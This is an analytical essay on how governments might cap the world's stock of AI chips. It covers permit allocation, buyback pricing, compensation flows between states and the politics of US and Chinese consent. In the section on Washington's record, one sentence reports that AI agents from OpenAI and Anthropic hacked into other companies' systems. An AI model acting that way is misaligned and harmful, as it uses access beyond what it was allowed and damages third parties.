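Free permits may also have slowed emissions cuts. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, while emissions in the energy sector, where power companies had to buy most of their permits, fell by nearly 30%. Part of that difference arose because replacing a coal plant with wind turbines is easier than making steel without coal.

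Governments could have protected profits with far fewer free permits. *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky, 2009) modeled a carbon market for the whole American economy and found that giving away less than 15% of the permits was generally enough to prevent losses in the eight industries that would otherwise suffer most. Giving away all of them more than doubled profits in many of these industries. *The Effect on Asset Values* (Burtraw, Palmer and colleagues, 2002) found that 7.5% of auction revenue would preserve the value of existing power plants.

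The share of permits an industry needs free is so small because its cuts are small compared with its remaining emissions. Suppose an industry cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 90 and permits cost €20 a tonne. The cuts cost at most €200, while permits for the remaining 90 tonnes are worth €1,800. If customers pay for the permits through higher prices, the industry needs only about a ninth of them free to break even.

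### Why chip owners would need a larger share

Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, in *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations*, give a formula that seems easy to apply to compute. When a few firms compete and each has constant production costs, the share of the industry's original emissions that free permits must cover to keep its profits unchanged is never more than its Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of the firms' squared market shares. If Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle split another 46% equally, the index is about 12%.

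But that figure would be far too low for a stock cap. The formula assumes that a firm can produce less without leaving expensive equipment idle, and the carbon studies cover much milder cuts. Goulder and colleagues point out that the value of the permits shrinks relative to the owners' losses as cuts deepen.

Suppose the world's chips earn $100 billion a year and cost $20 billion to run, so their owners make $80 billion before counting what they paid for the hardware. A cap now lets them run only a third of the chips, and governments auction the permits. There are three chips for every permit, so the owners bid against each other until the permits cost everything a chip can earn. The share of permits that would have to be free to make up for this depends on the elasticity of demand:

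| Elasticity of demand | Owners' earnings before the cap | Value of all permits | Share that must be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $80bn | $293bn | 27% |
| 1 | $80bn | $93bn | 86% |
| 2 | $80bn | $51bn | More than all of them |

If demand is fairly insensitive to price, free permits would overpay owners as badly as they did in Europe. If demand is very sensitive, even giving away every permit would leave owners $29 billion a year short. Nobody knows how sensitive demand is, so a government that fixed the free share in advance could easily give owners too much or too little.

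The government could limit the windfall from free permits by tying them to particular chips and letting them expire when those chips are five years old. Owners would have to buy permits for new chips at auction. The windfall would then end within a few years, even if the government had misjudged it at the start. Bruegel suggests giving free carbon permits only to companies that invest in cutting emissions. A compute agreement could similarly give free chip permits only to owners who let inspectors in.

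An auction also raises money. In the model by Goulder and colleagues, using the revenue to cut income taxes reduced the cost to GDP by about a third compared with giving all the permits away. Sending households equal checks instead removed that advantage, though it might win more votes.

### The rush before the baseline date

Any scheme based on past holdings needs a date on which to count them. If governments choose a future date, owners will buy more chips before then to raise their count. Suppose State B in the example raises its holdings from 10 to 15 million. Its first-year allotment rises from 6 million permits to 8.2 million. State A responds by going from 40 to 60 million, which returns both states to their original shares. At the 2025 price of about $31,000, they have together spent $775 billion on 25 million H100-equivalents that can't run under the cap.

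Setting the cutoff date in the past prevents this, provided that governments haven't hinted at it beforehand. But moving the date back by a year would leave out about 60% of all the compute sold, and the states and companies that expanded most recently would object. The scheme would also depend heavily on old records, but Nvidia often delivers to server assemblers rather than to the final owner.

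Benchmarks need a baseline too, because they depend on output measured over some period. Averaging several years makes a last-minute surge less profitable. Population is the only basis in the example that a state can't inflate by buying hardware, though the compute-rich states would never accept it.

### What a buyback should pay

Governments could buy the chips they want to retire, instead of dividing up permits. The original price is easy to check because suppliers report their sales. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing was about $264 billion from early 2022 to October 2025. But an owner who bought a chip three years ago has probably earned back much of the price in rent, so refunding the full price would be too generous.

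Book value allows for age but depends on the depreciation schedule each company chose, so a payment at book value would favor companies that assumed a long life for their servers. American companies have been able to deduct the full price of most new equipment from their taxable income since early 2025. At the normal corporate tax rate, taxpayers have already covered about a fifth of the cost through this deduction, so the payment should be taxable.

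A cap would leave no independent market price for chips, which would otherwise be the fairest price for governments to pay. The price would change as soon as anyone expected the cap to pass, so governments would have to decide whether to use the price from before or after the news. They would also be by far the largest buyer, and their rules would determine what the chips were worth.

Germany's coal auctions offer a way around these problems because the owners named their own price. Chips would be harder to auction because they earn so much while their owners wait. An H100 that rents for $3 an hour and is busy 80% of the time brings in about $21,000 a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the yearly operating costs of a one-gigawatt data center at $0.9 billion, or about $1,400 per H100-equivalent, which leaves the owner about $19,600. If the government offers at most $20,000 for the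 chip this year and $18,000 next year, an owner who waits earns $19,600 and gives up only $2,000, so nobody would sell in the first round.

The threat of closure without payment would therefore have to come early, perhaps after a single round. The government would also have to be careful about which chips it bought. Germany's ranking favored the newest coal plants, but ranking chips by price per H100-equivalent would probably favor the oldest chips. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and are worth less, so their owners would bid lowest, and the government would spend its money on hardware that was about to be retired anyway.

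Bidders would also face little competition, because five companies own 71% of the compute. Germany negotiated with its two big lignite companies for the same reason, and paid several times the auction price. A government might do better to hold an auction for cloud companies and smaller owners first, then use that price as the starting point for talks with the largest owners.

A buyback that paid more than a chip cost to make would also encourage extra production, as the HFC-23 credits did. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Buying them at $31,000 each would cost $62 billion. The fund should pay only for chips delivered before a past date, and at less than the cost of a new one.

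States with little compute would get almost nothing from a buyback, but they might still have to contribute if the money came from an international fund.

### A rough price for the buyback

Suppose a stock cap takes effect after 2026 and bans new purchases, then a year later cuts the world's permitted compute to one third. Owners keep their newest chips and governments buy the rest. The estimate below starts from the roughly $800 billion of equipment that the five largest American owners bought in 2025 and 2026. It assumes that other owners, who hold 29% of the world's compute, paid similar prices, and it ignores equipment bought before 2025.

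| Price paid | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Cost of equivalent new equipment | $1 trillion |
| What the owners originally paid | $750 billion |
| Book value, written off over five years | $525 billion |
| Auction at 40% of book value | $210 billion |

The highest figure is based on the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. Computing equipment would be about $34,000 of that. Governments would be buying about 30 million H100-equivalents. The auction figure assumes the same discount as in the first German round, where winning bids averaged 40% of the maximum. That discount may be optimistic with so few sellers.

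So the plausible range runs from about $200 billion to $1 trillion, before counting buildings, power contracts or the lost sales of chipmakers.

Compensating shareholders would cost far more than buying chips. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger's model of a two-year pause starting in 2028, estimates that large cloud companies would immediately lose 34% of their value, chip companies 56% and AI developers 69%. The combined loss would be about $14 trillion at first and still about $11 trillion a year later.

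The model's totals deserve little trust. It assumes that investors would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, and one of its outputs implies a loss of $840 trillion, more than eleven times the value it gives for the whole S&P 500. Still, no fund could pay even a tenth of $14 trillion, so a scheme would have to cover only the chips and leave investors to bear the fall in share prices.

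### Notice without payment

The Dutch coal law gave most plant owners notice but no compensation. A similar scheme for chips would cost governments little, and the notice could be much shorter than ten years. The problem is what owners would do during the notice period.

At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent and net earnings of $19,600 a year, a new data center pays for itself in about two and a half years. If governments announced a stock cap five years ahead, owners could keep building for the first half of that period and still expect to recover their money. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would be about ten times larger by the time they stopped. Rents would probably fall as the stock grew, so owners would stop building sooner, but the world would still end up with far more compute than it had when the cap was announced.

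Governments would have to limit purchases from the day of the announcement. Existing owners could then earn higher rents from their chips for the rest of the notice period, and might gain overall even without any payment. Suppliers would have a better argument for help than the owners, because their sales would collapse almost immediately.

For states with little compute, notice combined with a purchase limit is about as bad as permits based on past holdings. They would have to stop buying at once, while the leaders kept their chips until the deadline. Exempting states below some minimum would make this fairer at little risk, as long as nobody could route chips through them to a larger owner.

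### Taking the companies into public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in the Guardian in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for public ownership of both companies, but only if they fail financially. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, often under local or regional ownership. They oppose a "golden parachute" for investors and would bring pay into line with the civil service.

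Under their proposal, public bodies would limit training according to its costs and benefits. This would amount to a national limit on training, although the proposal isn't about a compute cap. The government could also buy the companies cheaply if it waited for them to fail.

A government purchase of the companies would be harder to justify if a cap had caused their failure. Investors would say that the government had ruined the companies to buy them at a discount, and American courts usually ignore a fall in market value caused by the government's own plan to take the property. One commenter on Schneier's blog saw no need for a rescue, since someone would buy the pieces of a bankrupt company.

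The purchase also wouldn't include many chips, since both companies rent most of theirs. The government would mainly acquire models, staff and long leases. To get the hardware, it would have to buy data centers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are in no danger of failing.

If a government owned the chips, it could retire them without facing private claims, as the navies did with their battleships in 1922. Investors who expect no payment also have no reason to rush construction, though lenders might still take more risk if they thought the state would rescue the companies. Other countries would gain nothing directly. Some might trust an American government laboratory even less than a private one, since it could more easily serve the military.

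### Who would pay whom

An international fund for chip owners would send money in an awkward direction. Suppose governments set up a $525 billion fund, enough for the buyback at book value. They share the cost as they share the regular budget of the United Nations, to which the United States contributes 22% and China about 20%. The fund pays out according to where the compute is, using Epoch AI's figures:

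| | Pays in | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $116bn | $378bn | +$262bn |
| China | $105bn | $53bn | −$52bn |
| Everyone else | $304bn | $95bn | −$209bn |

China would pay its main rival more than $50 billion, and countries with hardly any AI chips would compensate some of the most profitable companies in history. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, moved money from rich countries to poorer ones.

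There is an economic case for paying anyway. If a cap lowers the risk of a catastrophe, everyone benefits, and $262 billion is about $33 for each person in the world. China might also gain more security from American cuts than it would lose in money. But paying would reward whoever had built the most dangerous amount of compute, and the next country to build a large stock would expect the same offer. Oil exporters made a similar demand for thirty years and got nothing, although some of them were far poorer than the United States.

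Payment within each country is much more likely. American taxpayers would pay American owners, as German taxpayers paid the owners of coal plants, and Congress could decide how much the owners deserved. Paying book value would cost about $378 billion, or $38 billion a year over ten years. Auctioning permits might cover this without new taxes. In the example with an elasticity of 1, the permits are worth $93 billion a year, more than the $80 billion the owners had been earning. Customers would then pay for the scheme through higher prices. With an elasticity of 2, the auction would raise too little to pay owners the full amount, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference if owners were to receive it.

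Governments can also compensate owners in ways that cost less than cash payments. They could rent restricted chips for safety research or scientific simulations, guarantee loans on data centers that need converting, or take over power contracts that a company can no longer use. A state that gives up the most compute could get a somewhat larger quota, as Japan did when it kept the *Mutsu*, or trade and security concessions unrelated to AI.

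Access to compute is probably the most useful offer for states that have little of it. If the world kept one third of about 45 million H100-equivalents, reserving 5% of that for these states would give them 750,000, worth about $15 billion a year at the rents above. The chips could stay in inspected data centers in the United States or China, so the reserve wouldn't spread hardware to places that are hard to monitor. But the host could cut off the users, and a government that had seen the US government withdraw two of Anthropic's models within days might want at least some of the hardware in its own territory.

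## Whether compute-rich states would be the main obstacle

Other governments could offer to pay for every chip that a cap idled in the United States. The offer would help only if financial loss was keeping the American government from signing. In *Veto Players* (2002), a book about why some governments change policy more easily than others, the political scientist George Tsebelis separates who can block a change from what those actors want. A state may be powerful enough to block a cap and want to do so for reasons that have little to do with its chips.

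### Who can block a cap

In Tsebelis's theory, a change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Suppose governments are deciding how far to cut the world's permitted compute, and each dislikes a cut that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. A government whose ideal cut is 10% will accept anything up to 20%, because a 20% cut is no worse for it than no cut at all. A government that wants 40% will accept up to 80%. If both must agree, only cuts of up to 20% can pass. Adding a third government that wants 15% makes no difference, since it would accept anything up to 30%. But if any of them wants no cut, no cut can pass.

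So the main obstacle is the veto player that wants the least change, which may not be the one with the most chips.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of the president and two thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 senators can always stop one. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it. Compensating owners, though meant to win over opponents, would make approval harder in one way unless the cap already needed a new law. Only Congress can authorize the spending, so the House of Representatives would have to agree too.

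China in effect has a single veto player, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping. Tsebelis argues that governments with few veto players can change policy easily and so find it harder to make lasting promises. Beijing could therefore join a cap quickly but could also leave it quickly.

Nvidia and Microsoft aren't veto players, because no treaty needs their signature. Their losses would affect an agreement only if they changed what a president or senator wants.

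A state's power to block an agreement also depends on how the talks are run. Saudi Arabia has been able to hold up the climate talks for decades because they run on consensus. The MIRI draft instead starts with the United States and China, and most other states would have to accept the terms or stay out.

### Why a government might refuse

Lost investment is the most obvious reason compute-rich states might be the main obstacle. A stock cap could strand hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment, and the resulting fall in share prices would hurt voters' pensions long before they noticed any gain in safety. No president wants to cause a crash, so these losses would matter even if no company lobbied against the cap.

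A government might care more about losing its military and economic advantage than about losing money. If AI comes to decide wars and drive growth, the country with the best AI would have an advantage that it could never buy back. A rival that cheated on a cap might gain that advantage instead, and compensation would do little to protect the country from a stronger enemy.

Leaders may also consider an AI catastrophe far-fetched. They would then see no benefit in a cap, so even a small cost would be enough to make them refuse.

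These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Decisive reason | Effect of full payment for the chips | Attitude to safety rules that idle no chips | What could change the government's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost investment | Wins consent | Relaxed | A glut that made chips nearly worthless |
| Lost advantage | Little | Hostile if they slow the leader | A rival catching up, or proof that it had stopped |
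| Disbelief | None, unless it covers every other cost too | Uninterested | An accident or new evidence |

In practice the reasons combine. A government that weighs costs against benefits will join if:

Chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × damage > lost investment + lost advantage − payments from abroad

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and a cap would halve the risk. The cap would cost the country $400 billion of investment and an advantage worth $1 trillion.

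| Government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Benefit of the cap | Joins without payment | Joins if others pay $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | No | No |
| 2.5% | $1.25 trillion | No | Yes |
| 10% | $5 trillion | Yes | Yes |

The payment changes the decision only if the government puts the chance between 2% and 2.8%. If the advantage were worth just $100 billion, that range would be 0.2% to 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can really put a price on a lead in AI. But the example shows why payment might have little effect on a government that dismisses the danger or takes it very seriously.

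The payments in the formula have to come from abroad. When American taxpayers compensate American owners, the country as a whole loses just as much, though the owners have less reason to lobby against the cap.

### What Washington has accepted and refused

On September 24, 2026, before a summit with Xi at the White House, President Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him as arguing for unfettered development to keep America's edge. Guardrails such as safety tests or accident reports wouldn't switch off any chips, so stranded hardware can't be his whole reason for opposing them.

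Five days later, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia each promised internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and none of the reported terms limits training or chips. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers, although they were unpopular and the midterm elections were five weeks away (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

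By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. If disbelief were the main obstacle, incidents like these should have moved the government toward limits. It went only as far as self-policing, with a line in the accord that the steps might one day become law. Either Trump didn't see the incidents as signs of a possible catastrophe, or he did and cared more about staying ahead.

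Trump's remarks in November suggest that he sees some danger in AI, but not much. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would reject an international cap more directly. Yet the same day he told NBC News that he and Xi both saw minimal guardrails as a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

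The United States and China have made two agreements on AI, neither of which requires the United States to give up any of its lead or its companies to give up any chips. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. In November, the two presidents agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

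Cases are most revealing when protecting the lead costs American companies money. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Some of those customers were renting chips from American owners.

Four days later, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, because "China will take all of them". He also urged American communities to bargain hard with developers, telling them that the developers "have plenty of money" and to "Take it" (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). He said that he would stop a planned data center in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). These statements suggest that protecting the owners' investments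 was not his main concern.

The tax threat is weak evidence by itself. Trump hadn't discussed it with his officials, and only Congress can impose a federal tax. He also wants the jobs and construction at home, so the threat fits a concern for domestic investment as well as for the US lead in AI. And in 2025 his government gave up a little of that lead for money by letting Nvidia sell weaker AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

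Judging by the record, resistance to a cap seems to come more from fear of losing the advantage than from fear of losing investment, along with considerable disbelief in the danger. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has offered the United States full compensation for a cap and seen how it responds.

### How much of this is the companies' doing

The companies that profit from an AI race have also spent years telling the US government that it must win one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming paper, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began to use those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the Senate that the United States could fall behind Chinese competitors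 if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government's 2025 AI plan and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster and relax copyright rules.

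Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China doesn't get powerful AI first, while Nvidia has called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

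The industry has backed the argument with money. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political committee Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. The stock cap in the earlier example would strand $360–410 billion of equipment. For the owners of that equipment, $100 million would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of the cap by 0.03 percentage points.

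It is much harder to show that the lobbying worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. American defense officials also had reasons to worry apart from the lobbying, because of China's 2017 plan. Transformer isn't neutral either. Its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also supported research groups that shaped the first export controls on AI chips, according to a disclosure in the article.

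Nvidia's experience helps to separate companies' influence from the government's own aims. Nvidia is among the most valuable companies in the world and wants to sell to China. It won partial access in 2025, but the government tightened the rules again in November 2026, after it emerged that Nvidia's chips were reaching China despite them. A company can evidently get export rules loosened, but officials also have a view of the national interest that its lobbying doesn't control.

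Compensating the owners of compute might be enough to end Washington's refusal if lobbying is the cause. But if officials would want the lead in AI anyway, compensation would only silence the loudest opponents, and Washington would still block the agreement.

### Executives who want to slow down

Some of the people with the most to lose say they would accept limits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. He signed the White House accord but called it only "a start". In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion but warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would delay its share sale until the company could "make confident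 safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

A company that hopes to be worth $2 trillion has a financial reason to oppose any slowdown, but it could still support one out of self-interest. It risks little by supporting a limit that no government is about to adopt. A general slowdown might also protect a leading company from its competitors, which was part of the ozone treaty's appeal to DuPont.

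Amodei's idea of a slowdown may not include giving up the American lead. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. A company can want its industry to slow down and still agree with the government about China.

Voters are another possible source of change. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Bragg reports that voters favored limits on data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures in 2026, and that Democrats who campaigned on AI beat Republicans in four states. Many of these voters were thinking of electricity bills, and they might answer differently if China were sure to keep going. Still, Congress could change its position on AI much faster than the United States could lose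 its lead in chips.

### Would a cap help China or hold it down?

Xi has sounded more open to limits than Trump. At the September summit, Xi called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions in Shenzhen in November. But Xi also told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that AI was an engine of growth and urged them to adopt it more widely. News reports of the two summits mention no Chinese proposal to limit compute.

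A cap looks attractive to China at first sight, since the United States would have to give up far more. Whether it really is depends on how China expects the race to go without one. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Permits based on past holdings would freeze that ratio. Without a cap, it would change with each country's growth:

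| Growth of China's stock each year, relative to America's | American lead after five years without a cap | American lead under a cap based on past holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 22 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| The same | 7.2 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 25% faster | 2.4 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 50% faster | China slightly ahead | 7.2 to 1 |

Even this unequal cap would protect China if it expects to fall further behind, but would make its inferiority permanent if it expects to catch up. A cap that allowed both countries the same amount would suit China in every row, so the United States would refuse it.

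China's behavior gives mixed signals about which future it expects. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may legally buy, because the country is trying to develop its own. A government that feared defeat within a year or two would probably take every chip it could get. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, though he has an obvious reason to say so. The new American limits on renting chips abroad will slow China's growth in the short run. The limits should make a cap more attractive to Beijing, but they also give it less reason to trust the country proposing one.

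Chinese leaders may also have different goals for AI. Transformer reports that their main national AI plan doesn't mention superintelligence or AI that matches humans at most tasks. The plan focuses on bringing AI into factories and other industries. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the state hasn't gathered the country's compute into one large project. But the latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and companies such as DeepSeek openly pursue it.

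A government with these priorities could accept a cap on training runs without losing much, because its factories could go on using existing models. A cap on chip stocks at today's shares would be much worse for it, since putting AI into a whole economy takes a lot of chips. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence also have little reason to let American inspectors into their data centers to prevent it.

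Japan faced a similar choice in 1922, when it accepted a battleship limit set at 60% of the American one under the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1934, after failing to win equality, it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. China would start from a weaker position than Japan did, at 14% of the American level.

### Bargaining between unequal states

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticizes Plan A for lacking decision procedures, also questions whether China would want such a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies. The essay argues that a rising, confident power is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect.

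A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would need a deal less and the United States would need one more. This is a fair answer to the claim that no deal is possible, but it doesn't show that both countries would ever want one at the same time. The best time for a deal may be when neither country is confident of winning.

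Inequality between states also affects Plan A's threat of mutual destruction. In the discussion below the essay, its author points out that if the American economy came to depend on AI chips more than China's did, China might gain from carrying out the threat and could do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect a launched missile, whereas warnings of dangerous AI progress would come from experts who often disagree.

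Voting rules are no easier to agree on, because China wouldn't want a group of democracies to outvote it and the United States wouldn't give a casting vote to China's friends. The AI Futures Project responds that even a loose arrangement, in which governments settle each dispute as it comes, would be better than none, and that it would welcome a better design.

A falling cap makes this problem worse if both countries must agree to each cut, because either of them can then block every one. They could instead agree at the start that the cap falls by, say, a third each year unless both vote to hold it. Either country could then block a pause but not a cut. In Tsebelis's terms, they would have changed the status quo that a veto protects. Each could still leave the agreement, but leaving openly is a bigger step than voting against a cut.

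### Would belief in the danger be enough?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Others at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, think it would follow if leaders understood the risk. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. A president who believed this would see no advantage in building it first and would consider stranded chips a trivial loss compared with staying alive. In the formula above, the lost advantage would drop to zero and the benefit would be enormous.

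The argument is convincing for that belief, but weaker beliefs can lead to different conclusions. A leader who thinks superintelligence is dangerous only in careless hands has a reason to build it before a careless rival does. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could be catastrophic and keeps developing it. Suppose a president puts the risk from American AI at 10% and expects a worse outcome if China builds superintelligence first. More evidence of danger might then make the president more eager to beat China, unless it also showed that being first wouldn't help.

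Every veto player would have to take the risk seriously and have some assurance that the others did too. Verification would still matter even if they all did, because American senators can't see what Xi believes but could see what his data centers were doing if inspectors had access.

### The Gulf and the countries that make chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the compute-rich states with the least power to block a cap. They rely on American chips, and the United States decides how many they may have. If Trump carried out his threat to tax overseas data centers, their AI plans could suffer even without a treaty. They could refuse to admit inspectors, but the United States could respond by cutting off new chips.

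Lost investment probably matters more to the Gulf states' position on an agreement than to Washington's or Beijing's, because the Gulf states see AI mainly as a source of income after oil. A guaranteed share of the world's permitted data centers might satisfy them. But if the talks required consensus, Saudi Arabia could repeat the tactics it has used against climate agreements. These are all inferences from the Gulf states' economic plans, since nobody has made them such an offer.

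Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines stand to lose orders. The Netherlands and Japan have shown that they will accept some losses for security reasons. In 2023, under American pressure, both restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, with no international fund to compensate their companies. But this was a mild test, because demand was booming elsewhere and ASML's sales to China rose for a time as customers there bought the older machines that the rules still allowed. A stock cap would take away the main customers for the newest machines everywhere at once.

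South Korea has more at stake, since chips made up about a fifth of its exports in 2024. Its companies could sell some of their memory chips to makers of phones and ordinary computers, though at lower prices. Compensation could cover much of losses like these.

Taiwan's position is harder, because its chip industry also matters to its security. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack and gives the United States a reason to defend the island. A cap on production would weaken that protection, and no compensation fund could replace it. Most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, so it might not have a seat at the talks. The United States and China could agree on limits for Taiwan's factories without its consent, but the limits would work only if the chipmakers complied.

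### States with little compute

If states oppose a cap because of the investment they would lose, those with few chips should welcome one, since they would lose almost none. Many might still object to permits based on past holdings, which would keep their shares small. Developing nations asked for a bigger say in AI's future at the United Nations in September 2026, and Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safety, according to headlines in The Straits Times. Neither headline gives these governments' views on a cap, and they may want to take part in decisions without wanting to own chips.

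The power of compute-rich states to block an agreement would depend on the forum. Any of them could hold up the text in a UN process that ran on consensus, but if the agreement began with the United States, China and the chip-making countries, the others could only refuse to join.

Governments have accepted a treaty this unequal before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to work toward disarmament. Nearly every state joined, including many that thought the terms unfair. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A country that rejected a compute cap would find it harder to follow India's example, because it would need advanced chips that only a few factories can make.
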